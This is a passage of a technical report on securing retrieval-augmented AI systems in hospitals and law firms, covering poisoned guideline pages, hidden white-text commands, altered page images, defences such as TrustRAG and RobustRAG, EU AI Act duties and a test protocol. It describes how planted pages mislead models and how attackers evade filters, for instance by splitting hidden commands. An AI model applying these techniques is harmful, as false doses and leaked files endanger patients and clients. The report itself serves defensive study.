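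Summaries are harder to control because they mix sources. A partner at a law firm might ask for an overview of all current cases and save it where the whole firm can search it. Each case file still has the right permissions, but the overview reveals its contents to people who may not open the file. The safest rule is to give a summary every restriction that applies to any of its sources. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes checking every recipient's permissions before any text reaches the model. A summary for ten people could then draw only on pages that all ten may open, even if the partner who requested it can see everything.

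## Defences and what they cost

Permission checks control who can read a page, but a hospital also has to control who can add or change one. Researchers have studied attacks more than defences. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.4% of the literature on RAG security concerns poisoning attacks and 14.9% concerns defence frameworks. Much of the work on defences covers only text, and Shereen and colleagues found no defences designed for multimodal poisoning when they ran their experiments.

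### Control over what enters the knowledge base

The simplest defence is to hold every new or changed file until a second person approves it. This can stop false doses, hidden instructions and altered page images if the reviewer can spot them. But nobody can see white text on a white page or a pixel change of 8 levels out of 255, and a law firm can't refuse the documents an opponent discloses.

Keeping outsiders' files in a separate collection helps. If questions about doses search only approved guidelines, a supplier's leaflet can't displace the guideline, however closely it matches the question. But a doctor who asks about a new drug may get no answer until someone approves its leaflet.

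RAGRank, a method in the survey by Tran and colleagues, keeps everything in one collection but adds each source's authority to the retrieval score. A page from a source with little authority then has to match the question more closely to be retrieved. The hospital would still have to decide which source has more authority on each subject, because a local protocol sometimes overrides a national guideline.

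A digital signature can reveal changes to a file after it leaves its publisher. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key. The hospital checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one byte. The check would catch a copy of the guideline with 25 mg in place of 2.5 mg, but not a leaflet that the supplier itself signed with a false dose, because a signature shows who issued a file, not whether its contents are true. Scans of paper documents have no signature to check. Checking a signature takes almost no time, so the main difficulty is persuading publishers to sign and deciding what to do with files from those who don't.

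With versioning, the system records when each edition took effect and which edition it replaced, so it can search only the current one. This protects against outdated guidelines as well as forgeries. An attacker gains nothing by putting a later date on a forged copy if the system accepts new editions only from the publisher of the old one. Lawyers still need old versions for claims that arose under earlier rules, so the system should filter them by date instead of deleting them.

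### Comparing the extracted text with the page

To find text that people can't see, a program can extract the characters stored in a PDF, render the page as an image and run OCR on it. Extracted words that OCR doesn't find may be hidden. This catches white text, text off the page and text in hidden layers.

OCR errors also produce mismatches. If OCR misreads one word in a hundred, a 500-word page has about five mismatches, and a rule that flagged every mismatch would send more than 99% of such pages to a reviewer. A rule that flagged only ten or more missing words in a row would ignore most OCR errors and still catch a typical hidden command, although an attacker could evade the rule by breaking the command into short pieces. A language model can make the comparison instead, but when Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to do this on résumés, it raised many false alarms.

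The operator can also discard the stored characters and index only what OCR reads from the image, which keeps white text out of the knowledge base. But for a clean digital file, this replaces exact characters with OCR output, which may contain a wrong digit.

Both methods do their extra work once per page, when the system builds its index, so the doctor's question takes no longer to answer. Neither method catches a forged dose in ordinary type, because the stored text and the image agree. They also miss pixel changes that don't alter the words. To catch the forged dose, a program could compare each number with the one in the previous edition and ask a pharmacist to confirm any change.

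### Filters for suspicious pages

Some filters check for signs that a document is unnatural, such as high perplexity, which means that a language model rates the text as improbable. An optimised string of odd words should score high. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of planted and genuine texts overlapped considerably, so a threshold would either miss many planted texts or reject many genuine ones. A fluent false paragraph written by GPT-4 has few unnatural features for such a filter to detect.

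TrustRAG's filter relies on planted texts being similar to one another. When an attacker has a language model write several passages for one question, the passages are usually closely alike. The filter divides the embeddings of the retrieved texts into two clusters and checks how much wording the texts in each cluster share. It removes a cluster of near-copies but keeps a cluster of differing texts, since some of them may be genuine.

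The filter works well against several planted texts but poorly against one. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, two planted texts produced the false answer for 93% of questions without the filter and 2% with it. With a single planted text, the rates were 73% and 50%. Zhou and colleagues designed the filter this way and leave single texts to a later stage. But the attacks on page images by Shereen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues need only one image per question, so a similar filter for images would probably miss them.

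The filter could also mistake genuine hospital documents for a coordinated attack, because they are often near-copies of one another. Three editions of a guideline, for example, share most of their wording. Zhou and colleagues tested only public question-answering collections, so how often this would happen is unknown.

Liang and colleagues tested filters for pictures on 180 of their Vis-Poison forgeries. TruFor, a program that detects edited images, blocked seven of them (3.89%). Their average score was 0.11, far below the threshold of 0.5. The team also had GPT-5.4 caption each picture, then searched the caption for planted commands and checked its claims on the web. This blocked 41 forgeries (22.78%). The same text check blocked every sample from PoisonedEye, an attack that uses written instructions, and many from attacks that put the false claim in text. It did worse on Vis-Poison because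 the captions often left out the altered detail.

Liang and colleagues do not report how many genuine pictures the filters would block, which matters because genuine documents far outnumber forged ones. Suppose a hospital adds 10,000 pages, ten of them forged, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine pages. Staff would check about 100 genuine pages and, at TruFor's detection rate, most likely find none of the forgeries. Checking captions on the web would also help little with a hospital's internal protocols, which are not published online.

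### Retrieving more pages and rewording the question

If the system retrieves five pages instead of one, the model receives genuine evidence alongside the planted page. Shereen and colleagues tested this in the earlier version of their paper, using the retriever CLIP and the small generator SmolVLM. An image optimised for one-page retrieval produced the attacker's exact reply for 95% of test questions when it was the only page retrieved, and for none when the system retrieved five. A new image, optimised for five-page retrieval with sample pages in the other four places, succeeded for 95% of questions with one page and 100% with five. The attack targeting a single question followed the same pattern.

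Retrieving more pages stops an attacker who doesn't expect it. However, Vis-Poison, an attack that uses no optimised pixels, worked even without being adapted to this defence. When the system retrieved three pictures instead of one, the attack's success rate fell by only 3.3 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

On clean documents, retrieving more pages makes it more likely that the right one is included. In the collection of AI pages, ColPali ranked the right page first for 66% of questions and in the top five for 98%, compared with 58% and 94% for GME. But with five pages instead of one, the generator has to process about five times as many image tokens and may use an irrelevant page.

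Shereen and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each question before the search, so that the question no longer matched the wording the attacker had used. The universal image still succeeded for 95% of questions, and the targeted image was still retrieved and produced the intended reply. In the later version of the paper, however, paraphrasing made a targeted page rank first less often with ColPali. Paraphrasing therefore offers some protection with some retrievers, but it requires an extra model call before every search and may change the question's meaning, which is a serious risk when the question contains a dose or a date.

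### Answering from each source separately

If the model reads all the pages together, one planted page can influence how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from other passages.

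A majority vote shows how many planted pages such a system can tolerate. Suppose it retrieves k pages and the attacker plants m of them, which push out the m lowest-ranked genuine pages. Of the k − m genuine pages that remain, a give the right answer and b give the most common wrong one. The others have no answer, and the model abstains on them. The attacker does best by adding m votes to that wrong answer, so the right answer is certain to win only if

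a > b + m

If every genuine page gives the right answer, then a = k − m and b = 0. The condition becomes k − m > m, or m < k/2, so a system that retrieves ten pages can tolerate four planted ones. In practice many pages have no answer, which lowers the limit. Where there are genuine pages without an answer, the table assumes that planted pages push out only those.

| The ten pages before the attack | Planted pages tolerated |
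|---|---|
| All ten give the right dose | 4 |
| Four give the right dose, six give none | 3 |
| Four give the right dose, one gives an outdated dose, five give none | 2 |
| One gives the right dose, nine give none | 0 |

The outdated guideline in the third row lowers the limit because the attacker can forge evidence for its dose instead of inventing a different one. The guideline and the forgery then both count towards the same wrong dose.

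Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "2.5 mg" and "no more than 2.5 mg a day" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore has two other ways to combine answers.

One defence extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each word once per answer, so a planted passage can't raise the count by repeating a word. The system keeps the words that appear in enough answers and has the model write a final answer from them, without the passages. A drawback is that the doctor may not see a warning that appears in too few answers. For example, if three pages give the dose but only one mentions dialysis, the final answer may omit the dialysis warning.

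The other method, meant for longer answers, has the model compute next-token probabilities from each passage separately, then adds up each token's probabilities across passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the top two totals are close, the system can use the token the model would have written without any passages.

### What the certificate guarantees

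Because a planted passage has limited influence, Xiang and colleagues can calculate the worst that any attacker could do. With keyword counting, an attacker can affect only whether words with borderline support are kept, since words with more support always stay and words with less are always dropped. They generate an answer for every possible combination of the borderline words and certify the question if all the answers are correct. If there are too many combinations to try, they count the question as uncertified.

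On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. With RobustRAG, 38% of the questions were certified, meaning that no planted text could make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knew everything about the defence. This figure is a lower limit, so the other questions are not necessarily vulnerable. Ordinary RAG had no certified questions.

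The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of the retrieved passages and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The main tests set that number at one out of ten. Five planted texts in five places, as in Zou and colleagues' main experiment, would far exceed that limit. The basic calculation also applies only if the attacker adds passages but leaves the genuine ones unchanged. Xiang and colleagues separately analyse attacks that change genuine passages, such as an employee editing the guideline itself.

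The calculation requires the genuine passages and the correct answer. Researchers have both for a test set, but a hospital doesn't have them when a doctor asks a new question. The 38% therefore describes the system only on the test questions and can't certify the answer to the doctor's question.

### When only one page has the answer

Voting depends on several genuine pages each containing the answer. Xiang and colleagues state that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, or even a person reading them could not answer reliably. This condition is hard to meet even for text. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer. At that rate, a system that retrieves ten texts has about three useful ones and can tolerate two planted ones.

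Voting can work less well on document collections, where few pages may be relevant to a question. In the collection of AI pages that Shereen and colleagues used, each of the 100 questions has exactly one relevant page, and in the restaurant reports the average is 2.5. If the system retrieves the one relevant page and one forged page, the vote is tied, and with two forged pages the false answer wins. Retrieving 50 pages would not help, because the other pages are irrelevant to the question. The system could refuse to answer when there is a tie, but then an attacker could block any answer with a single forged page. This is an inference from how the methods work, since neither study tested voting on page images.

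A dosing table is a likely example, because the maximum dose for severe kidney disease may appear in one cell of one guideline, and any other pages that mention it may be from older editions. Reading pages separately also causes problems when the answer spans several pages. A model given only the second half of a table may not be able to interpret its columns. RobustRAG can group several passages, which gives the model more context but leaves fewer groups in the vote.

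After the clustering filter, TrustRAG has the model generate text about the question from memory, as extra evidence. The model then compares this with the retrieved texts, discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and selects either memory or the documents as the basis for its answer. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, TrustRAG answered 83% of questions correctly at a poisoning rate of 100%. Apparently every retrieved text was planted at that rate, so most of the correct answers must have come from the model's memory.

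Checking retrieved pages against what the model learned in training works for encyclopedia facts but could be harmful in a hospital. The hospital's internal protocol was not in the training data, so the check can't confirm that the genuine page is correct. If the training data included an older national limit that the protocol deliberately lowers, the check may reject the genuine page for contradicting that limit.

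A 2026 method called IRAG, by Luo, Feng, Gu and Xia, extends isolation to multimodal systems. According to Liang and colleagues, it separates the retrieved picture-text entries to reduce the influence of poisoned text. This makes it more like RobustRAG than TrustRAG, which compares the retrieved texts with one another and with the model's memory. Separation should stop a false caption on one entry from changing how the model reads another. Separation alone can't show that a picture contains a false detail, and if only one genuine entry has the answer and a poisoned entry contradicts it, the system still has to choose between them.

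Xiang and colleagues ignore dates and rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Signed provenance is harder to fake, since an attacker can't forge a valid signature without the publisher's key. A system could therefore let one signed guideline override any number of unsigned pages, but it would then depend entirely on the publisher being right.

### Newer defences for pictures and pages

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) describes a system that produces three candidate answers and chooses between them based on the reliability of their sources. One answer comes from the model's memory, one from retrieved text only, and one from text and pictures together. The researchers tested four combinations of generator and selection method in 16 settings, each with a clean and a polluted version, and the best balanced score was 0.816. Combining all the evidence proved brittle.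 The balanced score alone doesn't show how much accuracy the method loses on clean documents, and producing three candidates takes more computation than producing one.

*VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains multimodal models to write an analysis of each retrieved item before they answer. The training method scores parts of this text separately, so a model can learn which part of a long analysis was wrong. This should help a model ignore irrelevant or misleading items. But if the system retrieves five pages, a doctor has to wait while the model writes five analyses, and a well-made forged table may look sound in all of them.

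*RobustVisRAG* addresses poor scans. In page-image systems, blur, noise, low light and shadow harm both the search and the answer because the image encoder mixes up the damage with the content. The method trains one path through the encoder to capture the damage and another to represent the meaning without it. Its developers report that it preserves efficiency. For a hospital with old paper records, poor scans may matter more often than any attack. However, handling them well is not evidence of protection against pixels that an attacker has altered to mislead the model.

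### Accuracy and delay on clean documents

Because a defence runs on every question and attacks may be rare, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary questions can outweigh the protection. Zhou and colleagues compared several defences for text in the same system. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy without an attack, then the range of false answers across the three collections when the attacker planted one text per question. Times are relative to ordinary RAG and come from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Astute RAG is an earlier method that also draws on the model's memory.

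| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | False answers under attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64% | 76% | 80% | n/a | not reported |
| Ordinary RAG | 82% | 76% | 81% | 24–48% | 1 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 54% | 45% | 56% | 22–28% | 11–12 |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 81% | 85% | 6–22% | 1.7–2.0 |
| TrustRAG | 84% | 84% | 89% | 4–8% | 2.1–2.3 |

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG lost 25 to 31 percentage points of accuracy on clean documents, and on MS-MARCO it barely reduced the number of false answers. With Mistral-Nemo-12B the loss was smaller, at 10 to 24 points. Xiang and colleagues' figure for RealtimeQA shows no loss. The studies used different questions and models, and Zhou and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so they may not have found its best settings. An operator should measure the loss on its own documents before choosing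 RobustRAG.

RobustRAG also needed 11 model calls per question, compared with one for ordinary RAG and three for TrustRAG. The operator can run the calls for separate passages at the same time to get an answer sooner, but this doesn't reduce the cost.

TrustRAG seems to improve accuracy as well as security, but the accuracy gain may depend on the test questions. GPT-4o did as well without retrieval as with it on Natural Questions, and the difference on MS-MARCO was one point (first row of the table). These questions test the model's memory more than its use of documents, which favours TrustRAG because it draws on that memory. Drawing on memory might lower accuracy on a hospital's own protocols. TrustRAG's clustering filter alone reduced clean accuracy by up to six points with GPT-4o and took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary RAG.

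Shereen and colleagues wrote that RobustRAG and TrustRAG both report significant drops on clean data. The table shows no such drop for the complete version of TrustRAG, so they may be referring to an earlier version of the TrustRAG paper. Zhou and colleagues state that their method does not cover images, so none of these figures measures the drawbacks of a defence in a system that reads pages as images.

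### Limiting what a hidden command can do

Operators usually mark where each retrieved page begins and ends, and instruct the model to treat everything in between as content. This adds almost no overhead, but the model may still follow a command between the marks.

In a stricter design, one model, with no access to other files or the internet, reads each page and fills in a fixed form with the drug, the kidney function, the dose and the unit. A program rejects anything that doesn't fit the form and passes the rest to the model that writes the answer. This limits prompt injection because the form has no field for a command to search for passwords or add a link. It doesn't limit poisoning, since a false dose of 25 mg still fits the form. The design also loses useful content for which the form has no field, such as the dialysis warning.

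RobustRAG's keyword method has a similar effect, because the final prompt contains only keywords. Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG cut the success rate of poisoning and prompt injection from over 90% to about 10%. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the result depended on the model. One injected text misled Mistral-Nemo on 50% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset without a defence and on 4% with RobustRAG. For GPT-4o, RobustRAG reduced the rate only from 41% to 38%, while TrustRAG reduced it to 1%.

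Other methods try to detect a command after the model has read it. TaskTracker, which Tran and colleagues include in their survey, measures how the model's internal activations change when it reads retrieved text. A large change suggests that the text has given the model a new task. The operator needs access to those activations, which commercial models normally don't provide.

### Checking the answer and tracing it to a page

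A groundedness check can't catch a forged dose, because the forged page supports it. Shereen and colleagues found that model-based checks also weakened once the attacker optimised the image against them. Comparing the dose with a source the attacker can't edit, such as the hospital pharmacy's list of maximum doses, would catch the forged 25 mg whatever the page contained. Pharmacists would have to keep the list current, and the check would help only with questions about values on the list.

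When someone notices a wrong answer, the operator needs to know which page caused it. The simplest way is to remove one page at a time and ask the question again, which takes five extra runs for five pages. If removing page three changes the answer from 25 mg to 2.5 mg, page three was responsible. But if the attacker planted two pages with the same false dose, removing either one may not change the answer. Trying every combination of pages takes 32 runs for five pages and 1,024 for ten.

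Newer methods need fewer runs. Tran and colleagues describe AttnTrace, which uses the model's attention to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed, and RAGForensics, which combines retrieval ranking, similarity to the question and effect on the output. A system that answers from each page separately has an advantage here because it already records which pages led to 25 mg.

Tran and colleagues point out that tracing is still mostly diagnostic and does little to prevent the next attack. Tracing helps only if the operator then removes every index entry made from the forged page, finds the earlier answers that used it and warns the doctors who received them.

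## What the law requires of high-risk document systems

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will legally require some of these safeguards, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system that shortlists job applicants almost certainly qualifies. A law firm's research tool normally doesn't, and the hospital's dosing assistant may not, although errors by either could do serious harm.

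Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital that builds its own system is therefore the provider. An organisation that uses somebody else's system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

### When a document system is high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The product route covers AI that is itself a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, credit, public benefits, migration and justice. Looking up treatment guidelines is not on that list, so a hospital using AI for this mainly has to consider the product route.

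A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects deviations from past decisions, or prepares for an assessment somebody else makes. The provider judges this itself, but has to document its reasons and register the system. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health or performance at work.

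In May 2026 the Commission published examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Several closely resemble document retrieval:

| What the system does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Converts applicants' files to another format or sorts degrees into standard categories | May be exempt |
| Searches CVs against a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist | High-risk |
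| Finds judgments for a judge by keyword or general area of law | Not high-risk |
| Selects precedents for a judge by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Builds a timeline from case evidence and links to the source of each event | Not high-risk |
| Gives a benefits official references to relevant laws and internal guidelines | May be exempt |
| Helps one party's lawyer prepare court documents | Not high-risk under the justice heading |

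The CV search and the keyword search for judgments could run on the same software, but a CV search that returns the five best matches excludes every other applicant. An applicant who ranks sixth may never learn why nobody called, whereas a judge who misses a judgment can search again. The CV search is still classified as high-risk if a recruiter makes the final choice or if the system is split into harmless-looking modules.

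Systems that write answers are harder to classify than search tools. The Commission considers a judge's tool likely to be high-risk if it identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text, or infers legal reasoning from several sources. Yet it exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises both decisions and search results. These positions are consistent if the test is whether the summary concerns the case before the judge. Under that test, a summary of court decisions on family leave would be exempt, but an answer about which decision governs a pending claim would not. The Commission's draft doesn't state this test, so a provider would take a risk by relying on it.

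The draft also leaves many consequential systems outside the high-risk class. Lawyers do not act on behalf of a court, so the commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested are not high-risk under the justice heading when lawyers use them. A bank's system for judging companies' creditworthiness from their accounts is also outside the class, provided that it doesn't evaluate individuals' finances.

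The companion draft on general principles states that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Medical-device rules and the dosing assistant

Whether the hospital's system is high-risk depends on the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), which covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Non-binding guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG 2019-11, excludes software that only stores records or performs simple searches, as well as software that provides literature or general treatment pathways without addressing an individual patient.

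A system that shows the doctor the guideline page on severe kidney disease is therefore probably not a medical device, while one that reads a patient's kidney results from the record and recommends 2.5 mg probably is. A system that writes a general answer about dosing is somewhere in between, and its classification will depend heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

If the system is a device and informs treatment decisions, Rule 11 of the Regulation puts it in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An overdose could cause either level of harm. Devices in all three classes must be assessed by a notified body, which is an independent organisation, and this requirement also makes the system high-risk under the AI Act.

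The manufacturer must also provide clinical evidence, manage information security as part of software development, and specify protection against unauthorised access. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if a patient has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health. These duties already apply, but the AI Act's duties for such devices do not yet apply.

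### Article 15 and the poisoned page

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would cover a misread table or two conflicting guidelines even without an attack. It must also resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

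The article then names the attacks that security measures must address where appropriate: poisoning of the training data, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The attempts to extract confidential pages fit this list fairly well, but a forged guideline in the knowledge base does not.

Article 3(29) defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and indexing a page doesn't change any parameters. So the forged guideline would count as training data only if the hospital also trained its retriever or generator on it. The guideline isn't an ordinary user input either, because the doctor didn't type or upload it.

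A retrieved page may count as input data, which the Act defines as data provided to a system, or directly acquired by it, from which it produces an output. The system acquires the page by retrieving it. On this reading, altered pixels and hidden commands are inputs designed to make the model err. A forged dosing table in ordinary type is harder to classify this way, because the model reads "25 mg" correctly and one could argue that only the page is wrong.

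The general duty to resist third parties is a stronger basis for covering attacks on the index. The list begins "shall include", so it need not be complete, and recital 76 of the Act mentions attacks on a system's "digital assets", which could include the index. But the duty concerns *unauthorised* third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, so a provider might argue that it doesn't apply when the hospital invited the supplier to submit its leaflet, or when an employee who changed the guideline had permission to upload files. The obvious reply is that such permission doesn't cover falsifying answers about doses.

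A narrower reading would treat a forged page as a content problem that the cybersecurity paragraph doesn't cover. Even on that reading, the duty of resilience to errors and inconsistencies would apply when the forgery contradicts a genuine page. The general duty seems the most natural basis for covering forged pages, and a provider that ignored the knowledge base because the list doesn't name it would have a weak argument.

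No court ruling or official guidance appears to have settled the point, and the Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions. They trace unintended changes in output to the model, its input data or its training data. Of these three categories, a stored page again fits best as input data.

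### What NIST and OWASP add

Voluntary guidance deals with retrieval more directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, revised in 2025. It separates attacks during training from attacks on a deployed system, and puts indirect prompt injection in the second group because the attacker controls a resource that the system reads while running. Since current defences are incomplete, NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that injection can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material. For example, it suggests letting the model access such material only through a well-defined interface, similar to the fixed form for drug, dose and unit.

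The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of security specialists, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker edits a document in a RAG repository. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank eighth and include leaks between users with different permissions, embedding inversion and poisoned documents. OWASP illustrates them with a résumé that has white text on a white background. It recommends checking documents for hidden content before indexing them, enforcing permissions inside the vector database, and logging retrievals.

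OWASP's entry on data poisoning explicitly covers embedding data as well as training data, while the AI Act's list leaves unclear whether embedding data is included. OWASP's entry is not binding by itself, but it would make it difficult for a provider to claim that it could not have foreseen a poisoned knowledge base. A buyer can also make the entry's recommendations binding by writing them into a contract.

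### Data, records and human oversight

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for training, validation and testing data, but not for the knowledge base. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If retrieved pages count as input data, a hospital that leaves a superseded guideline in the index of a high-risk system could breach Article 26.

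Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems the Act doesn't specify what each entry must contain, but for remote biometric identification the log must include the reference database and the input that produced a match. A document system needs an equivalent record of the question, the pages that reached the generator and their versions, so that someone can reliably trace a wrong dose to the page that caused it.

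Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its answers and stop it. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Showing the source page next to the answer helps them check it, but it won't reveal hidden text.

### Dates and missing standards

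These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July, postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Annex III uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and assistance to judges |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products covered by Annex I, such as dosing software that is a medical device |
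| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the first two dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Except for those for public authorities, systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Adding pages to an index probably isn't such a change, but replacing the retriever might be. On 3 December 2026, the law firm William Fry still gave the same two high-risk dates in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

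Some security duties start earlier under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers many software products but not medical devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A flaw like EchoLeak would not trigger this duty if researchers had demonstrated it but no attacker had exploited it.

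Harmonised standards are meant to translate the AI Act's general wording into technical requirements. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

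At that point only one harmonised standard was available, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It doesn't give one for Article 15. A provider can therefore have an approved quality management process but no harmonised benchmark for resisting poisoned pages. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman also called for more openness from the organisations involved in writing the remaining standards.

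### Which duties a test can measure

The Act sets no pass mark for accuracy or security. Tests can provide evidence of compliance with most of its duties, but someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

| Duty | What a test can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the system reaches its declared accuracy | What level is appropriate |
| Resilience to errors | Accuracy lost on poor scans and conflicting pages | When a system is "as resilient as possible" |
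| Resistance to attack | End-to-end success of planted pages and hidden commands | Which attacks to try and what rate to accept |
| Suitable input data | Share of indexed pages that a newer edition has replaced | Whether the collection is representative enough |
| Records | Whether staff can trace an old answer to its pages | Which other events the log should contain |
| Human oversight | Share of deliberately wrong answers that reviewers catch | Whether reviewers have enough authority in daily work |

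A system can pass a compliance checklist without being robust. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal article into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A system could pass that check with a report showing that planted pages falsify 60% of the targeted answers. Until a harmonised standard sets limits, the provider has to choose its own before it sees the results, and justify them by the harm a wrong answer could do.

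## How to test a system before and after deployment

A hospital that has decided how many false answers it can accept needs a test that can show whether its system exceeds that number. It can borrow methods from published benchmarks, but it will have to build much of the test from its own documents.

### What existing benchmarks cover

In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first Chinese security benchmark for RAG. The language model DeepSeek drafted questions from news articles, with at least eight supporting passages for each question, and the researchers kept 100 after checking them by hand. They then planted four kinds of text: repetitive passages that contain only part of the answer, genuine passages with a changed fact, disguised advertising, and fake safety warnings that claim the evidence is distorted and tell the model to refuse.

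All four attacks made answers worse across the 14 retrievers, filters and generators in the test. Some smaller generators resisted them better than GPT-4 or DeepSeek, so a hospital can't assume that a stronger model is safer.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 poisoning attacks and seven defences in a benchmark known as RAG Security Bench. The attacks worked well on five standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them. They also found that multimodal systems were vulnerable. Tran and colleagues list five benchmarks in their survey, including this one. Three of the others cover competing attackers, small changes to the symbols in a question, and textbooks that contradict what the model learned in training. The datasets they list for all five contain only text.

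*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a medical benchmark of 9,697 cases built from exam questions and research abstracts. The user's question contains a malicious command in 644 cases, and a retrieved document does in 582. The rest are harmless or borderline. Every case comes with its documents already selected, so the benchmark tests only what the model does after retrieval.

| Benchmark | Material | Attacks | Size | Adaptive attacks | Field |
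|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRAG | Chinese text | Four kinds of planted text | 100 questions | None reported | News |
| RAG Security Bench | Mainly text | 13 poisoning methods | 5 question sets, 10 expanded versions | Not a stated feature | General knowledge |
| MPIB | Text | Commands in questions or documents | 9,697 cases, no search | None reported | Medicine |
| M3DocVQA, VisDoMBench, OpenDocVQA | Page images | None | About 21,000 to 206,000 pages each | n/a | Various |
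| ViDoRe V3 | Page images and text | None | 26,000 pages | n/a | Ten collections, one pharmaceutical |

None of these benchmarks combines page images, attacks and a high-stakes field. Two attack studies come close. Zhuang and colleagues planted altered pages in ViDoRe's healthcare collection but measured only retrieval, so their results don't show whether a model would have repeated a false dose in its answer. Yang and colleagues measured a medical system's answers, but that system retrieved scans with reports instead of document pages.

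*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 evaluation studies and describes none that combines all three. The survey's search ended in April 2026, so a newer benchmark may exist.

### A protocol in nine steps

The table gives an order for testing a document system and shows which steps are based on published work. Nobody has yet validated the whole sequence.

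| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision and the harm a wrong answer could do | Published severity scale in medicine; the list of local decisions is a proposal |
| 2. Fix the attacker's access and budget | Published |
| 3. Measure performance without an attack | Published, and standard in document benchmarks |
| 4. Plant items in a collection of realistic size | Published for text; using a copy of the operator's own pages is a proposal |
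| 5. Run fixed and adaptive attacks | Published, but adaptive attacks are rare |
| 6. Score retrieval, generation and end-to-end results | Published |
| 7. Repeat with defences on | Published, but often without the rate of false alarms |
| 8. Measure whether human reviewers catch the errors | A proposal, based on the oversight duty in the AI Act |
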